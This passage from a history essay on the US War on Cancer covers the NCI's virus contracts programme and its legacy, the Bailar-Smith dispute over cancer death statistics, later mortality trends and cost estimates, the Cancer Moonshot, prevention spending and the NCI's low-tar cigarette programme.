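The NCI spent six times as much on the contracts as on its own virology grants, and the contracts went to far fewer scientists than the NIH's grants did. Members of the groups that reviewed contracts generally held generous contracts themselves, and new members tended to get them. Until June 1973, contractors often sat on the group that reviewed their own work. Contracts were renewed almost automatically, and the committee blamed this for some of the poor research. It also criticized NCI staff for writing contracts that supported their own laboratories, and called their position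 "embarrassing if not illegal".

Its most serious charge was that the programme's targets had become vague since 1964 while the budget kept growing, until the programme seemed to have become "an end in itself". Any mission runs this risk if the people running it can't tell whether they are getting closer to its goal. The programme's scientists could always report another animal virus, but these discoveries brought a human vaccine no closer. Baker later counted more than 200 animal viruses that the NCI and its scientists had identified.

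The committee didn't want to close the programme or cut its budget. It thought that viruses probably caused some human cancers, and it wanted to keep:

- a single programme in which investigators shared results;
- the supply of standard viruses, cells, animals and chemicals;
- the development work and mass screening that could never win a grant in open competition.

It recommended opening the supplies to any qualified scientist, since some had been unable to get them because they were outside the programme. It also recommended that the NCI end every existing contract within three years and let the holders compete with newcomers before panels made up mostly of outsiders. The advisory board accepted the recommendations.

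### The NCI's reply

John Moloney, who ran the programme, directed the NCI's answer, which the Cancer History Project reprints from June 1974. The NCI reported that the contracts supported some 2,290 people, including about 600 professionals and 230 trainees, and that their work had led to 1,183 publications in fiscal 1972. That is about two publications per professional, at roughly $36,000 per publication. The NCI gave no such figure for grants, so the count can't show whether contracts or grants were better value. It also doesn't address Zinder's main complaint, which was about who could get the money.

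The NCI also objected to the comparison with $7 million. It pointed out that other parts of the NIH were spending heavily on cancer-related virology, and that the programme was "in addition to" their work. This correction was fair, because the contracts were large but not dominant compared with all $58 million of such grants.

The NCI replied that scientists from outside the government already made up the largest group on its panels, and that 14 reviewers voted on each project by secret ballot. A secret ballot would have improved on the voting Wade described. But a scientist from outside the government isn't independent if he depends on contracts from the same programme.

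The legal argument was that the programme had authority only to make contracts, and only with institutions, so federal rules prevented it from letting outside scientists direct the work. This explains why officials couldn't run contracts like grants, but not why basic research should have been done under contract in the first place, when nobody yet knew enough to specify what to buy.

### How the programme ended

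The NCI yielded to criticism of how it reviewed contracts. By July 1975, according to The Cancer Letter's *NCI Staff Recommends Moving Cooperative Groups Into DCT*, it had appointed an advisory committee of outside scientists and two review committees with no NCI members. Contract applications began to look like grant applications. Harold Amos of Harvard, who had criticised the Act's effect on basic research the year before, was monitoring the changes for the advisory board and thought they could not be judged for about another two years. Moloney also separated his staff's laboratories from the office that managed contracts. He denied that contracts had gone to "cronies" but said he could see how it might look that way.

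He hadn't given up the goal. That same month, in The Cancer Letter's *Anticancer Vaccine Trials Due In Three-Four Years*, he predicted that a vaccine, probably against leukaemias or sarcomas, would reach clinical tests by 1979.

Instead, the programme broke up. Spending on its contracts peaked at about $44 million in 1975 and had fallen to $37.4 million by 1978. That year Arthur Upton, the NCI's new director, decided to phase out contracts for basic research in favour of grants. He also moved virology grants into the same division, and Moloney left for a post in Upton's office. The Cancer Letter's *Virology Contract Phaseout To Cut $5 Million In FY 1980* describes the NCI as keeping its contracts for materials and for some applied work, much as Zinder's committee had wanted.

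### What the search produced instead

The programme produced no general cancer vaccine, but Scheffler argues that it transformed cancer research by leading scientists from viruses to the cell's own genes. In 1970 Howard Temin and David Baltimore independently discovered reverse transcriptase, the enzyme that retroviruses use to copy their RNA into DNA, which allows their genes to enter a cell's chromosomes. In 1976 Michael Bishop, Harold Varmus and their colleagues traced the cancer-causing gene in Rous's chicken virus to a normal gene in healthy birds, which the virus had picked up. Such genes, called oncogenes, can cause cancer without a virus when something alters them or switches them on. Bishop and Varmus won the 1989 Nobel Prize for this work. Peter Vogt (2026) notes in *Cancer Genes* that several oncogenes found in retroviruses became the basis of successful drugs.

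Scheffler and Aviles (2022), in *State planning, cancer vaccine infrastructure, and the origins of the oncogene theory*, argue that the virus programme itself led to this change, which historians used to describe as a break with the virus theory. Huebner and Todaro had been promoting their own oncogene theory, in which cells inherit the genes of viruses, and used their contracts to test it. To look for a vaccine, the NCI had to build a national network of laboratories with shared materials, and those laboratories produced the evidence that undermined the original assumption. One reviewer of *An Ungovernable Foe*, the sociologist Natalie Aviles's later study of seventy years of the NCI's laboratories, credits the virus programme with a crucial part in HIV treatment and the vaccine against human papillomavirus.

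HIV is also a retrovirus, and drugs that block reverse transcriptase became a mainstay of its treatment. Robert Gallo, whose NCI laboratory found the first human retrovirus linked to cancer and later worked on HIV, told an NIH interviewer that he had probably learned most of his retrovirology from Huebner's talks. By 1982 James Watson, a critic of the War on Cancer, was calling the programme's reputation as a failure "unfair".

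Funding for tumour virus research also put the viruses into many more laboratories, and in January 1973 the biochemist Paul Berg and others held a meeting at Asilomar in California on the danger to the people handling them. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* traces both this meeting and some early work on gene cloning to the boom in animal virus research. But Berg had sought money for his own cloning experiments from the American Cancer Society, a charity, which makes it harder to credit the NCI with that work.

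### Would grants have done as well?

These by-products are real, but they justify the programme only if grants would have produced them later or not at all. Reverse transcriptase is the best evidence for grants, since neither Temin nor Baltimore had programme money when they found it, though Baltimore did get his virus from the programme. The NCI then supplied $4.5 million worth of virus to people studying the enzyme, and officials claimed that ten years' work had been done in about one. Several virologists told Wade that grants would have been slower but sounder, and one estimated that grants could have done the programme's work for a sixth to a tenth of what it had spent. Neither the officials nor the virologists had measurements to support these claims.

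The case for contracts is strongest for research materials. The NCI began mass-producing viruses before there was much demand for them, which no ordinary grant applicant would have asked to do. Huebner's work on the proteins of one group of retroviruses needed a substance that cost about $1 million a gram, and even critics of the programme conceded that a grant panel would probably have refused to fund it.

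In 1979 the first contractors had to apply for grants, which came close to testing whether grants could have funded their work. Some, including Norman Davidson of Caltech, scored well enough to be sure of funding, while others failed. James Duff, the NCI official responsible, thought the test unfair because these scientists had had the least time to prepare. He also expected work on unfashionable viruses to do worse than the molecular studies reviewers favoured at the time. Grants would probably have paid for much of the basic research but fewer of the surveys and speculative projects. That fits the arrangement the NCI ended up with, and it suggests that the programme's main mistake was to use the same kind of contract for research questions and supplies.

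So much money went into molecular biology that important discoveries were likely under almost any system. IrishHealthPro reports Scheffler's estimate that the NCI spent over $6.5 billion, in 2017 dollars, on cancer viruses in fifteen years, more than the Human Genome Project cost. That total presumably includes grants, because fifteen years of the programme's budget at the 1972 level would come to $735 million, or under $6 billion even with every dollar converted from 1964 prices. People also choose which by-products to count after the event, as they would with the computing programmes of the 1980s, and nobody can list what the NCI might have learned by spending more on the other causes of cancer.

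### The viruses that did matter

The hypothesis was partly right. Viruses probably cause closer to a tenth of cancers than the one in six reported by Medical Xpress (2019), because estimates of that size usually include a bacterium that causes stomach cancer. Human papillomavirus causes cervical cancer and hepatitis B causes liver cancer. Neither is a retrovirus, and vaccines now prevent both infections. The German virologist Harald zur Hausen proposed the link between papillomavirus and cervical cancer in 1976, and researchers identified the two most dangerous types in 1983, according to *Viral oncogenesis in cancer*.

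In 1978 Upton brought eminent scientists together to review the state of cancer research, and two Nobel laureates, Baruch Blumberg and Baltimore, argued about hepatitis B. Blumberg, who had discovered the virus, wanted to pursue a vaccine. Baltimore objected that nobody understood how the infection caused cancer, and Blumberg answered that doctors often made vaccines without knowing such things. According to Scheffler, Baltimore ended the exchange by saying that even preventing every case of liver cancer in Africa would not meet their mandate to deal with cancer in the United States.

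## Cancer deaths since 1971 and the changing verdict

The American death rate from cancer was still rising in 1976, the year by which some of the Act's supporters had hoped for a cure. The rate peaked in 1991 and has since fallen by about a third. Critics in the 1980s were therefore judging the Act while the rate was rising, and defenders today are judging it after a long decline, but the two groups have also disagreed about which figures to trust.

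### Choosing a measure

The number of deaths is a poor guide, because the population was growing and ageing, and cancer mostly kills older people. Statisticians correct for both with the age-adjusted death rate. They work out the death rate in each age group, weight it by that group's share of a fixed "standard" population, and add up the results:

age-adjusted rate = 100,000 × Σ (group's share of the standard population × deaths in the group ÷ people in the group).

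The result is the number of deaths per 100,000 people if the age mix had never changed.

John Bailar, a statistician at Harvard, and Elaine Smith of the University of Iowa used this rate in a widely reported attack on the results of cancer research. Their paper, *Progress Against Cancer?* (1986), first compared several measures. The last two rows of the table cover white Americans only.

| Measure | Years | Start | End | Change |
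|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1962–82 | 278,562 | 433,795 | +56% |
| Deaths per 100,000 | 1962–82 | 151.0 | 188.8 | +25% |
| Age-adjusted deaths per 100,000 | 1962–82 | 170.2 | 185.1 | +8.7% |
| Age-adjusted new cases per 100,000 | 1973–81 | 368.2 | 399.4 | +8.5% |
| Five-year survival, relative to people of the same age and sex | 1973–78 | 46.8% | 49.2% | +5.1% |

Cancer was getting much worse, slightly worse or slightly better, depending on the measure. Bailar and Smith chose the age-adjusted death rate for all cancers combined, partly because a single total stops people from picking the cancers that suit their case. By that measure, they wrote, "we are losing the war against cancer". They called some 35 years of effort, most of it on treatment, "a qualified failure" and wanted research to shift towards prevention. They thought the NCI's recent goal of halving the age-adjusted death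 rate by 2000 was unrealistic.

Colleagues had told Bailar and Smith to leave out lung cancer, since smoking caused nearly all of the rise in it. Without lung cancer, the cancer death rate had fallen 13% since 1950 instead of rising 8%. Bailar and Smith replied that stomach and cervical cancer should then be left out too, because those rates had dropped for reasons that had little to do with treatment. With all three left out, the rate was 130.1 deaths per 100,000 people in 1950 and 128.9 in 1980.

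### The trouble with survival rates

The NCI preferred to measure progress by the share of patients alive five years after diagnosis, and aimed for 50%. But earlier diagnosis can raise this figure without anyone living longer. Suppose a tumour will kill a man at 70. If doctors find it when he is 67, he dies within five years. If they find it when he is 64, he counts as a survivor, although he still dies at 70.

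Bailar and Smith put more weight on the fact that screening also finds growths that look like cancer under a microscope but would never have harmed anyone. If 50 of 100 patients survive for five years, and screening adds 25 people with harmless growths, then 75 of 125 survive. The survival rate rises from 50% to 60%, even though the same 50 people die.

Bailar and Smith had evidence that this was happening. Reported breast cancer jumped in 1974, when the wives of the President and Vice President made their diagnoses public and many women went for screening, but there was no matching change in deaths. In trials of lung cancer screening, doctors found more tumours in the screened group, at earlier stages, and those patients survived longer after diagnosis. Yet about as many people died in the screened group as in the comparison group. The lung trials are the stronger evidence because participants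 were assigned to screening at random. The trials don't show that every gain in survival was an illusion, and Bailar and Smith accepted that deaths among people under 30 had fallen notably.

### What the critics answered

Peter Greenwald, who ran the NCI's prevention division, objected to judging the whole effort by a single statistic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Accuracy of Critical Report Questioned*. His main complaint was about timing. The Cancer Letter's *DCPC Board Approves New CCOP RFA* (1986) reports his example that 18% of the people who died of breast cancer in 1982 had been diagnosed before 1972. James Holland, a pioneer of chemotherapy, added that the trials showing drugs after surgery helped breast cancer patients had only appeared around 1976, and local doctors took years to adopt the treatment.

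Bailar and Smith replied that most cancer deaths come within two or three years of diagnosis. Breast cancer was the main exception, and it caused only 9% of cancer deaths. Any major improvement in treatment by 1981 should therefore have been visible in the 1983 death rates, but none was. Their reply is a good answer about the delay between treatment and death, but it doesn't address the delay between a research grant and a new treatment, which is usually much longer.

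Deborah del Junco and John Annegers, of the University of Texas, objected that a single rate hid opposite trends. Between 1950 and 1980 the death rate fell in every age group they listed below 50 and rose in every group above. Excluding lung, stomach and cervical cancer, the rate fell in every group below 65. They suspected that part of the increase among older people came from doctors getting better at naming cancer on death certificates. Bailar and Smith answered that the 31% drop at ages 30 to 34 meant about 8 fewer deaths per 100,000 people, while the 21% rise at ages 65 to 69 meant 125 more.

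This part of the dispute is about values as much as facts. An official at the Food and Drug Administration proposed counting the years of life lost before 65. By that measure, the loss from cancer had fallen by 4.1% between 1979 and 1984. Bailar and Smith objected that this measure counts a death at 70 as no loss, though their own counts a death at 80 the same as a death at 8.

### The second verdict, in 1997

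Eleven years later, Bailar and Gornik (1997) updated the figures in *Cancer Undefeated*. Adjusted to the 1990 population, the death rate rose from 189.6 per 100,000 in 1970 to 203.0 in 1991, then fell to 200.9 in 1994, still 6% higher than before the Act. Since 1970, deaths had fallen by about a quarter among people under 55 and risen by 15 to 20% among older people. Death rates from the main childhood cancers had halved, which Bailar and Gornik credited entirely to better treatment. But children under 15 accounted for only 1,699 of the nearly 530,000 cancer deaths in 1993. Bailar and Gornik still found the effect of new treatments on the death rate "largely disappointing".

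The NCI had announced a bigger fall, of 2.6% from 1991 to 1995. The National Cancer Institute (1997) explained that its figures ran for one more year and used the 1970 population as the standard. That population was younger, so it gave more weight to younger people, whose death rates had improved most. Neither choice is wrong, and both showed a decline. But rates based on different standard populations cannot be compared directly. For example, the same 1991 peak is 215 per 100,000 in The Hill's *America's war on cancer rages on* and 203 in Bailar and Gornik.

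The main disagreement was about why death rates had fallen. Samuel Broder, a former NCI director, thought it "insane" to credit early detection and not treatment, since finding a tumour early helps only if doctors can then treat it. Barnett Kramer of the NCI said that past trends often fail to predict what science will do next. In The Cancer Letter's *Critic Bailar Declares The Defeat Of Cancer Treatment* (1997), the editor asked Bailar why he wanted about two-thirds of the NCI's money to go to prevention. Bailar called two-thirds "a rubber number", based on his understanding of forty years of cancer research. His death rates were sound, but they couldn't show that prevention research would do better, and he and Gornik admitted that nobody could guarantee that it would.

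They did predict that the fall would continue, mainly because people had been smoking less for decades.

### After the peak

Cancer death rates kept falling. Researchers at the American Cancer Society, a charity that funds cancer research and campaigns for more of it, used the same measure to answer the earlier verdicts. *Declining Death Rates Reflect Progress against Cancer* (Jemal, Ward and Thun, 2010) reported that by 2006 the death rates for both men and women were below their 1970 levels. The society's *A Half Century of Progress in ‘War on Cancer’* (2021), published for the Act's fiftieth anniversary, compared 1971 with 2019.

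| Assessment | Years compared | Change in age-adjusted death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bailar and Smith | 1962–1982 | +8.7% |
| Bailar and Gornik | 1970–1994 | +6.0% |
| Jemal and colleagues | 1970–2006 | −11% for men, −6% for women |
| American Cancer Society | 1971–2019 | −27% |

Death rates fell for 12 of the 15 cancers in the 2021 comparison. Deaths from cervical and stomach cancer dropped by as much as 70%. The lung cancer death rate was 44% below its 1993 peak, according to AuntMinnie's *Cancer mortality declined by 27% over past five decades*. There was little progress against brain and oesophageal cancer, pancreatic cancer became deadlier, and the overall cancer death rate rose in parts of the South.

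Stomach and cervical cancer had the largest falls in death rates, but they are poor evidence that the War on Cancer worked, because both rates were already dropping before 1971. Stomach cancer has become rarer worldwide, for reasons that Bailar and Gornik said were not well understood. The smear test for cervical cancer was in use before the Act. The 2021 release also cites a 25-fold increase in the NCI's budget, but after inflation the increase was about fourfold.

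*Cancer statistics, 2026* (Siegel, Kratzer and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest death rate, 141.4 per 100,000 in 2023. That is 34% below the peak and, by a rough calculation from the society's two reports, 29% below 1971. The rate has fallen by about 1.5% a year since 2001. The NCI's goal of halving the death rate by 2000 has still not been met. The population is larger and older than in 1971, so the number of deaths keeps rising, to a projected 626,140 in 2026.

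Siegel and colleagues also report that five-year survival has reached 70%, up from 49% in the mid-1970s. In the American Cancer Society's *ACS Annual Statistics Report* (2026), Siegel calls this a "stunning victory". Bailar's objection to survival rates applies to this overall figure, but less to patients whose cancer had already spread at diagnosis, because such tumours are not harmless. Five-year survival in this group has doubled since the mid-1990s, from 17% to 35%. Better scanners may explain some of that gain, because they detect small amounts of spread that doctors used to miss and so add healthier patients to the group.

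The evidence that treatment helped is clearer for melanoma, a skin cancer, because the improvement appears in the death rate itself. Deaths per 100,000 people stayed level from 1988 to 2013, then fell 5.9% a year until 2017 as new drugs came into use.

### How long research takes to reach patients

The melanoma drugs came some forty years after the Act, but other discoveries took about two decades to reach patients. Trastuzumab, a breast cancer drug that blocks the product of an oncogene, reached them in 1998, 22 years after Bishop and Varmus's work on the chicken virus. In 1986 that research would not have affected the death rate, although it was one of the best results of the NCI's spending. Schilsky (2021), then chief medical officer of the American Society of Clinical Oncology, lists trastuzumab among the breakthroughs that followed from the new biology but still credits most of the fall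 in deaths to the drop in smoking.

If money granted in 1972 took fifteen years to produce a treatment, and doctors took five more to adopt it, the death rate could not have responded until the early 1990s, which is when it began to fall. But a fall was also due about then because smoking had begun to decline decades earlier. The timing fits both explanations, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

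A long lag also makes a programme hard to criticise, because its managers can always say that the results are on their way. Bailar and Gornik complained that people had been saying this for decades about one approach after another. Some gains after 1971 also came from earlier research, including the work that produced the first successful drugs for childhood leukaemia. If the lag excuses the NCI's record in the 1970s, earlier funders deserve credit for some of that decade's gains.

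One remedy is to look for earlier signs of progress. At the Senate's request, the NCI set up a committee on how to measure progress, which reported in 1990. It recommended tracking deaths, cases and survival, along with advances in knowledge and changes that would affect those figures later, such as people giving up smoking. These earlier signs would have made the 1986 verdict less bleak, but they are easier to inflate because scientists and officials must judge which advances matter.

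### Was it worth the money?

In 2008 the Harvard economist David Cutler calculated that the age-adjusted cancer death rate rose by 8% from 1971 to 1990 and then fell by 13% by 2004. He estimated that this fall added about half a year to American life expectancy. He ranked screening first among the causes, followed by changes in behaviour and then treatment, which he thought had helped at a high cost. Because he divided the improvement among its immediate causes, he could not show how much of each the NCI had paid for, or how many people would have had screening or given up smoking without the War on Cancer.

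In 2010, Darius Lakdawalla and his colleagues estimated the value of the gains in cancer survival. They used registry records to measure how much longer patients were living after diagnosis, and an economic model to estimate what people would pay for the extra time. They found that patients' life expectancy rose by about four years between 1988 and 2000. This added 23 million years of life, worth about $1.9 trillion, or some $82,000 for each added year. Doctors, hospitals and drug companies received between 5% and 19% of the value, and patients kept the rest.

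These numbers depend on survival after diagnosis, the measure that Bailar distrusted. The period also includes a surge in prostate cancer testing that found many tumours without symptoms. Cutler's result is a rough check on the numbers. About 39% of Americans get cancer, so four extra years for each patient would add about a year and a half to average life expectancy. Cutler found that the whole fall in cancer deaths, whatever its causes, added only half a year over a similar period. Early diagnosis, harmless tumours and fewer deaths from other diseases probably explain much of the difference.

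Even so, the gain is large next to the spending. Thurman, in *Curing cancer or curbing immigration*, puts American investment in cancer research since 1971 at $180 billion, or about $322 billion after inflation. On the $1.9 trillion estimate, research would have paid for itself if it had caused about a sixth of the gain. If the true gain was only a third as large, research would have had to cause about half of it. This comparison is unfavourable to the programme because it counts 54 years of spending but only 12 years of benefits. It also doesn't show what share of the gain the research caused, which is the main question.

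Tracing drugs back to grants does not show how much the funding achieved either. Thurman writes that more than 100 cancer drugs have reached the market in half a century and that nearly all are traceable to NCI money. A drug can be traceable to that money because its inventors relied on it, or only because one of many papers behind the drug came from an NCI-funded laboratory. Without the NCI, private firms or foreign governments might have paid for the same work a little later.

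A 2019 study by Pierre Azoulay and three other economists comes closer to showing what would have happened without extra funding. They used quirks in the NIH's funding rules to find research areas that got more money for reasons unrelated to their promise, much as Myers did with NIH competitions. Each extra $10 million led to two to three more patents by private companies. This is good evidence that public research money produces inventions that would otherwise have come later or not at all. But the study covers the whole NIH and measures patents rather than lives saved. It also can't show whether declaring a war on cancer produced more than the same money would have through ordinary grants.

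### What happened in other countries

Several other countries had no comparable campaign, though none is a perfect control for the United States. In a letter replying to Bailar and Smith, World Health Organization officials reported that across 28 developed countries, including the United States, age-adjusted cancer deaths rose by 19% among men and fell by 2% among women from 1960 to 1980. Lung cancer was the main reason for the increase. The American rise was therefore not a uniquely American failure.

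Cancer death rates also fell outside the United States. Australia's age-adjusted rate fell by 32.9% between 1995 and 2015, according to *Changes in cancer incidence and mortality in Australia over the period 1996–2015*. The American rate fell by about 24% over the same years, based on yearly trends reported by Siegel and colleagues. Some of that gap may come from the use of different standard populations. In Canada, death rates for most cancers also peaked decades ago, according to Warkentin, Ruan and colleagues (2024) in *Progress in site-specific cancer mortality in Canada over the last 70 years*.

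This shows that a country can have the benefits without running the mission, but not that American research was useless, because Australian and Canadian doctors use American discoveries. It also weakens the usual estimate of lives saved. Siegel and colleagues calculate that the decline has averted 4.8 million deaths since 1991, by comparing actual deaths with the number there would have been had death rates stayed at their peak. That is a fair description of the decline, but it doesn't measure the effect of the War on Cancer, because Americans were already smoking less and the death rate would probably have fallen anyway.

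### The Cancer Moonshot

In 2016 the government again invoked Apollo when it launched the Cancer Moonshot, led by Vice President Joe Biden, whose son Beau had died of brain cancer the year before. The programme aimed to make a decade's progress in five years, and Congress authorised $1.8 billion for it through 2023. That was about $260 million a year, a small addition to an NCI budget of around $6 billion and a far weaker boost than the 1971 Act had given.

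President Biden relaunched the Moonshot in 2022 with a clearer target of cutting the cancer death rate by at least half over 25 years. Speaking to The Hill, George Demetri of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute repeated the old objection to the Apollo comparison but thought the goals were laudable.

Unlike "conquering" cancer, this goal can be checked. Its difficulty depends on the baseline year. Boscoe (2019) projected that, on existing trends, the death rate would reach half its 1991 level in 2046. Halving the 2022 rate by 2047 is much harder because it requires a fall of about 2.7% a year, nearly twice the recent pace. At the recent pace, the rate would fall by only about a third. The actual rate fell by 1.5% from 2022 to 2023, in line with the earlier trend, but no programme could have changed it so soon.

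The Moonshot did not last long enough to be tested against its 25-year goal. Congress did not renew its dedicated funding when it ran out in 2023, and the White House effort ended when Biden left office in January 2025, less than three years after he set the goal.

The NCI has proved more durable, although it lost its special priority long ago. The Cancer Letter's *An opportunity for Trump*, a 2025 opinion piece by the director of Brown University's cancer centre, gives its share of the whole NIH budget:

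| Year | NCI share of NIH budget |
|---|---|
| 1966 | 13% |
| 1971 | 16% |
| 1976 | 25% |
| 1990 | 18% |
| 2000 | 16% |
| 2005–2025 | 13–14% |

The advantage the Act gave cancer research over other research peaked within five years and had disappeared by about 2005. The NCI's budget rose from $4.6 billion in 2003 to $7.3 billion in 2023, but consumer prices rose slightly faster, so its purchasing power fell a little.

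In 2025 the Trump administration proposed cutting the NIH's 2026 budget by about 40%, to $27 billion, roughly its 2003 level before adjusting for inflation. Siegel and colleagues warned in January 2026 that the cuts threatened further progress. Congress rejected the cuts, and the spending law it passed early in 2026 kept the NCI's budget at a little over $7 billion.

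## Tobacco and prevention in the War on Cancer

Bailar wanted most of the NCI's money to go to prevention, but he couldn't show how many deaths prevention had averted. Goddard, Castle and their co-authors, a team led by NCI researchers, published an estimate in December 2024. *Estimation of Cancer Deaths Averted From Prevention, Screening, and Treatment Efforts, 1975-2020* attributes eight out of ten of the deaths averted from five common cancers to prevention and screening. Most of that gain came from people smoking less. In the 1970s, when the mission was at its height, the NCI spent less than 1% of its budget on smoking.

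### Deaths averted since 1975

The five are breast, cervical, colorectal, lung and prostate cancer. For each, the researchers took computer models that a research network had already published and extended them to 2020. The models simulate successive generations of Americans, using national data on smoking and other risks, new cases, survival and deaths from other causes. They also include how widely doctors used each test and treatment, and how well it worked. The researchers then compared the deaths with the number there would have been without any advances.

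The figures below come from NIH's *In five cancer types, prevention and screening have been major contributors* (2024). The expected total is the sum of the five rows.

| Cancer | Expected deaths (million) | Averted deaths (million) | Credit to prevention and screening | Credit to treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 9.20 | 3.45 | 98% | 2% |
| Breast | 2.71 | 1.00 | 25% | 75% |
| Colorectal | 3.45 | 0.94 | 79% | 21% |
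| Prostate | 1.01 | 0.36 | 56% | 44% |
| Cervical | 0.37 | 0.16 | 100% | 0% |
| All five | 16.7 | 5.94 | 80% | 20% |

Less smoking averted about 3.4 million deaths, screening 1.4 million and treatment 1.2 million. Excluding lung cancer, screening accounted for 55% of the averted deaths and treatment for 45%. Treatment averted the most deaths from breast cancer, about 750,000. That partly supports James Holland's 1986 claim that the benefit of treatment had yet to show up in the death rate.

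The estimates for screening are less certain than the one for smoking. In the models, prostate screening averted about 200,000 deaths. But a large trial that the NCI launched in 1991 found that screening had no significant effect on deaths from prostate cancer, according to *How vision and leadership shaped the U.S. National Cancer Institute's 50-year journey* (Kaluzny and O'Brien, 2020). Many men in the comparison group had the test anyway, which may have hidden a benefit. In the same trial, screening cut deaths from colorectal cancer by 26%. Dropping the prostate figure would lower the total for prevention and screening by only 4%.

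The researchers point out that the five cancers cause less than half of all cancer deaths, and that the results may not apply to the rest. They chose these cancers partly because doctors have ways to prevent, detect or treat them. The study does not cover childhood leukaemia, testicular cancer or melanoma, where new drugs clearly helped. The researchers also did not count the harm screening does through false alarms and the treatment of harmless tumours. Goddard and Castle ran the NCI's divisions for cancer control and prevention, so they had an interest in the answer.

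Evidence from other countries supports the result for smoking. *Progress in cancer epidemiology* estimates that between 1989 and 2021, the European Union had 1,156,000 fewer lung cancer deaths among men than it would have had at 1988 death rates, and 622,000 more among women. The men and women went to the same hospitals and had the same drugs, so better treatment can't explain the difference. Warkentin and colleagues report that Canadian men began to give up smoking in the 1960s and Canadian women in the 1980s. Lung cancer death rates in Canada peaked in 1989 for men and in 2008 for women.

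### What the NCI spent on prevention

The NCI spent $815 million in fiscal year 1977. The table groups the main items listed in The Cancer Letter's *White House FY 1979 Budget Probably Will Give NCI $900 Million*.

| Purpose | Spending ($ million) | Share of NCI budget |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment research | 227.8 | 28% |
| Cancer viruses | 99.5 | 12% |
| Chemicals, radiation and other physical causes, except smoking | 90.0 | 11% |
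| Cancer control | 58.5 | 7% |
| Epidemiology | 32.0 | 4% |
| Nutrition | 7.5 | 0.9% |
| Smoking and health | 6.6 | 0.8% |

Three years after the Zinder committee criticised its virus programme, the NCI was spending fifteen times as much on cancer viruses as on smoking. Its division responsible for "cause and prevention" spent $144 million, about 42% of it on viruses, 39% on chemical and physical causes, and less than 5% on smoking. The word "prevention" in the name of a budget line is therefore weak evidence that the money went to the causes that killed most people.

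The cancer control programme is also a poor measure of prevention, because much of it served treatment. In 1978 an association of community cancer centres asked Congress to confirm that the programme's money was for getting new treatments to local doctors, according to The Cancer Letter's *Kennedy Plans One Year Act Renewal, Followed by Three Year Bill*. Peter Greenwald, who took over the NCI's cancer control work in the early 1980s, later complained that people had counted any study of the causes of cancer as prevention, even though none of that work involved doing anything to reduce the number of cases.

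Treatment researchers also competed for the money in small prevention programmes. *Between Prevention and Therapy* (Cantor, 2012) describes the NCI's diet programme, which started because parents of children with leukaemia wanted to know how to feed them. Congress widened it to cover diet as a cause of cancer. Its director, Gio Gori, proposed spending 45% of a budget of about $5 million on causes and 45% on treatment. Treatment researchers objected, and their case was reasonable, since cancer and chemotherapy left many patients malnourished. The food and farming industries worried that the research would put people off their products. When the NCI's budget tightened in the mid-1970s, the programme had to compete with larger and better-established ones.

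Cantor notes that the NCI's cancer control work already concentrated on early detection and treatment before 1971, and the Act probably gave prevention more money than it would otherwise have had. But the Act required cancer control without guaranteeing funds for it, and Lester Breslow and other public health leaders had to campaign for the money in 1973.

Prevention's share today is hard to compare with the 1977 figure because the categories have changed. NCI's *FY23 Fact Book* puts "cancer prevention and control" at 5.6% of the budget, or about $400 million. That understates spending on prevention, because NCI counts research on causes and early detection separately, as its *FY24 Fact Book* explains. NCI's priorities are clearer in its 2027 proposal, which asks for another $4.3 billion, of which 13% would go to prevention and control, 20% to detection and diagnosis, and 40% to treatment.

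### The smoking resolution

The Act had given cancer scientists direct access to the White House through the National Cancer Advisory Board. In November 1973 the board passed a resolution naming cigarettes as a prime factor in the rise of lung cancer, and asked for it to be publicized. Four months later The Cancer Letter reported that the White House had lost or overlooked the resolution. Neither the White House nor the NCI had made it public, so the board asked for a press conference.

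In June 1974 the board adopted the resolution again. This time its chairman, Jonathan Rhoads, promised to send it to members of Congress himself, as well as to the President. The resolution attributed 70,000 American deaths a year to cigarettes and called for laws that would let federal agencies reduce the danger, which The Cancer Letter took to mean limits on tar and nicotine. Watergate was about to bring Nixon down, so his silence may have been neglect rather than a decision.

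Nixon had left the post of surgeon general empty. Americans smoked a record 602 billion cigarettes in 1974, 3% more than the year before, according to The Cancer Letter's *More RFPs for Smoking/Health Projects Planned for Release*.

The next serious attempt came in 1978, when the health secretary, Joseph Califano, proposed spending $23 million a year on smoking research and education and raising taxes on strong cigarettes. A commission set up by the American Cancer Society wanted to go much further by raising the federal tax of 8 cents a packet, phasing out support for tobacco prices and having the government regulate cigarettes. The Cancer Letter predicted that this would start one of the fiercest fights in Congress that century, and noted that earlier bills had done badly against the tobacco lobby. President Carter soon weakened Califano's campaign. According to *Califano's Cigarette Campaign*,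 Carter said that research should aim to make using tobacco "even more safe than it has been in the past".

### The less hazardous cigarette

For ten years, the NCI had been trying to do what Carter described. It began work on a safer cigarette in 1968, according to a National Academies timeline. Gori, who also ran the diet programme, later took charge of the work. An advisory panel, the Tobacco Working Group, included scientists from the cigarette companies alongside academics and officials.

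*Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, a history of a similar federal programme on tooth decay, gives the NCI's reasons for inviting the tobacco companies. The institute assumed that the companies wanted to sell safer cigarettes and knew things about the product that it did not. The companies would also have to manufacture whatever the researchers designed. But *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts that in 1954 the heads of the largest companies had set up their own research committee, partly to fund science that would cast doubt on the link between smoking and disease. Much of the proof came out only decades later, when lawsuits forced the companies to release their files.

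The programme appeared to work. By 1977 it had cost about $25 million, and The Cancer Letter credited it with a rush of new low-tar brands. Sales of lower-tar cigarettes rose from under 4% of the American market in 1970 to almost half in 1979. Ernest Wynder, who had helped establish the link between smoking and lung cancer, told the working group in 1975 that average tar had fallen from over 40 milligrams in 1950 to about 26. He called this "our first major triumph" and predicted that people who smoked no more than 20 cigarettes a day, each with no more than 15 milligrams of tar, would run a minimal risk of cancer. But he also warned that a cigarette might cause fewer cancers and more heart attacks, and many at the NCI feared that people would smoke more if they thought it was safer.

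They were right to worry, because smokers who switched to low-tar brands often inhaled more deeply or smoked more. The Surgeon General's *The Health Consequences of Smoking* (1981) reported that the search had not produced a safe cigarette, and in 2001 the NCI found no evidence that fifty years of changes in cigarette design had benefited public health. Gori became a consultant to the tobacco industry.

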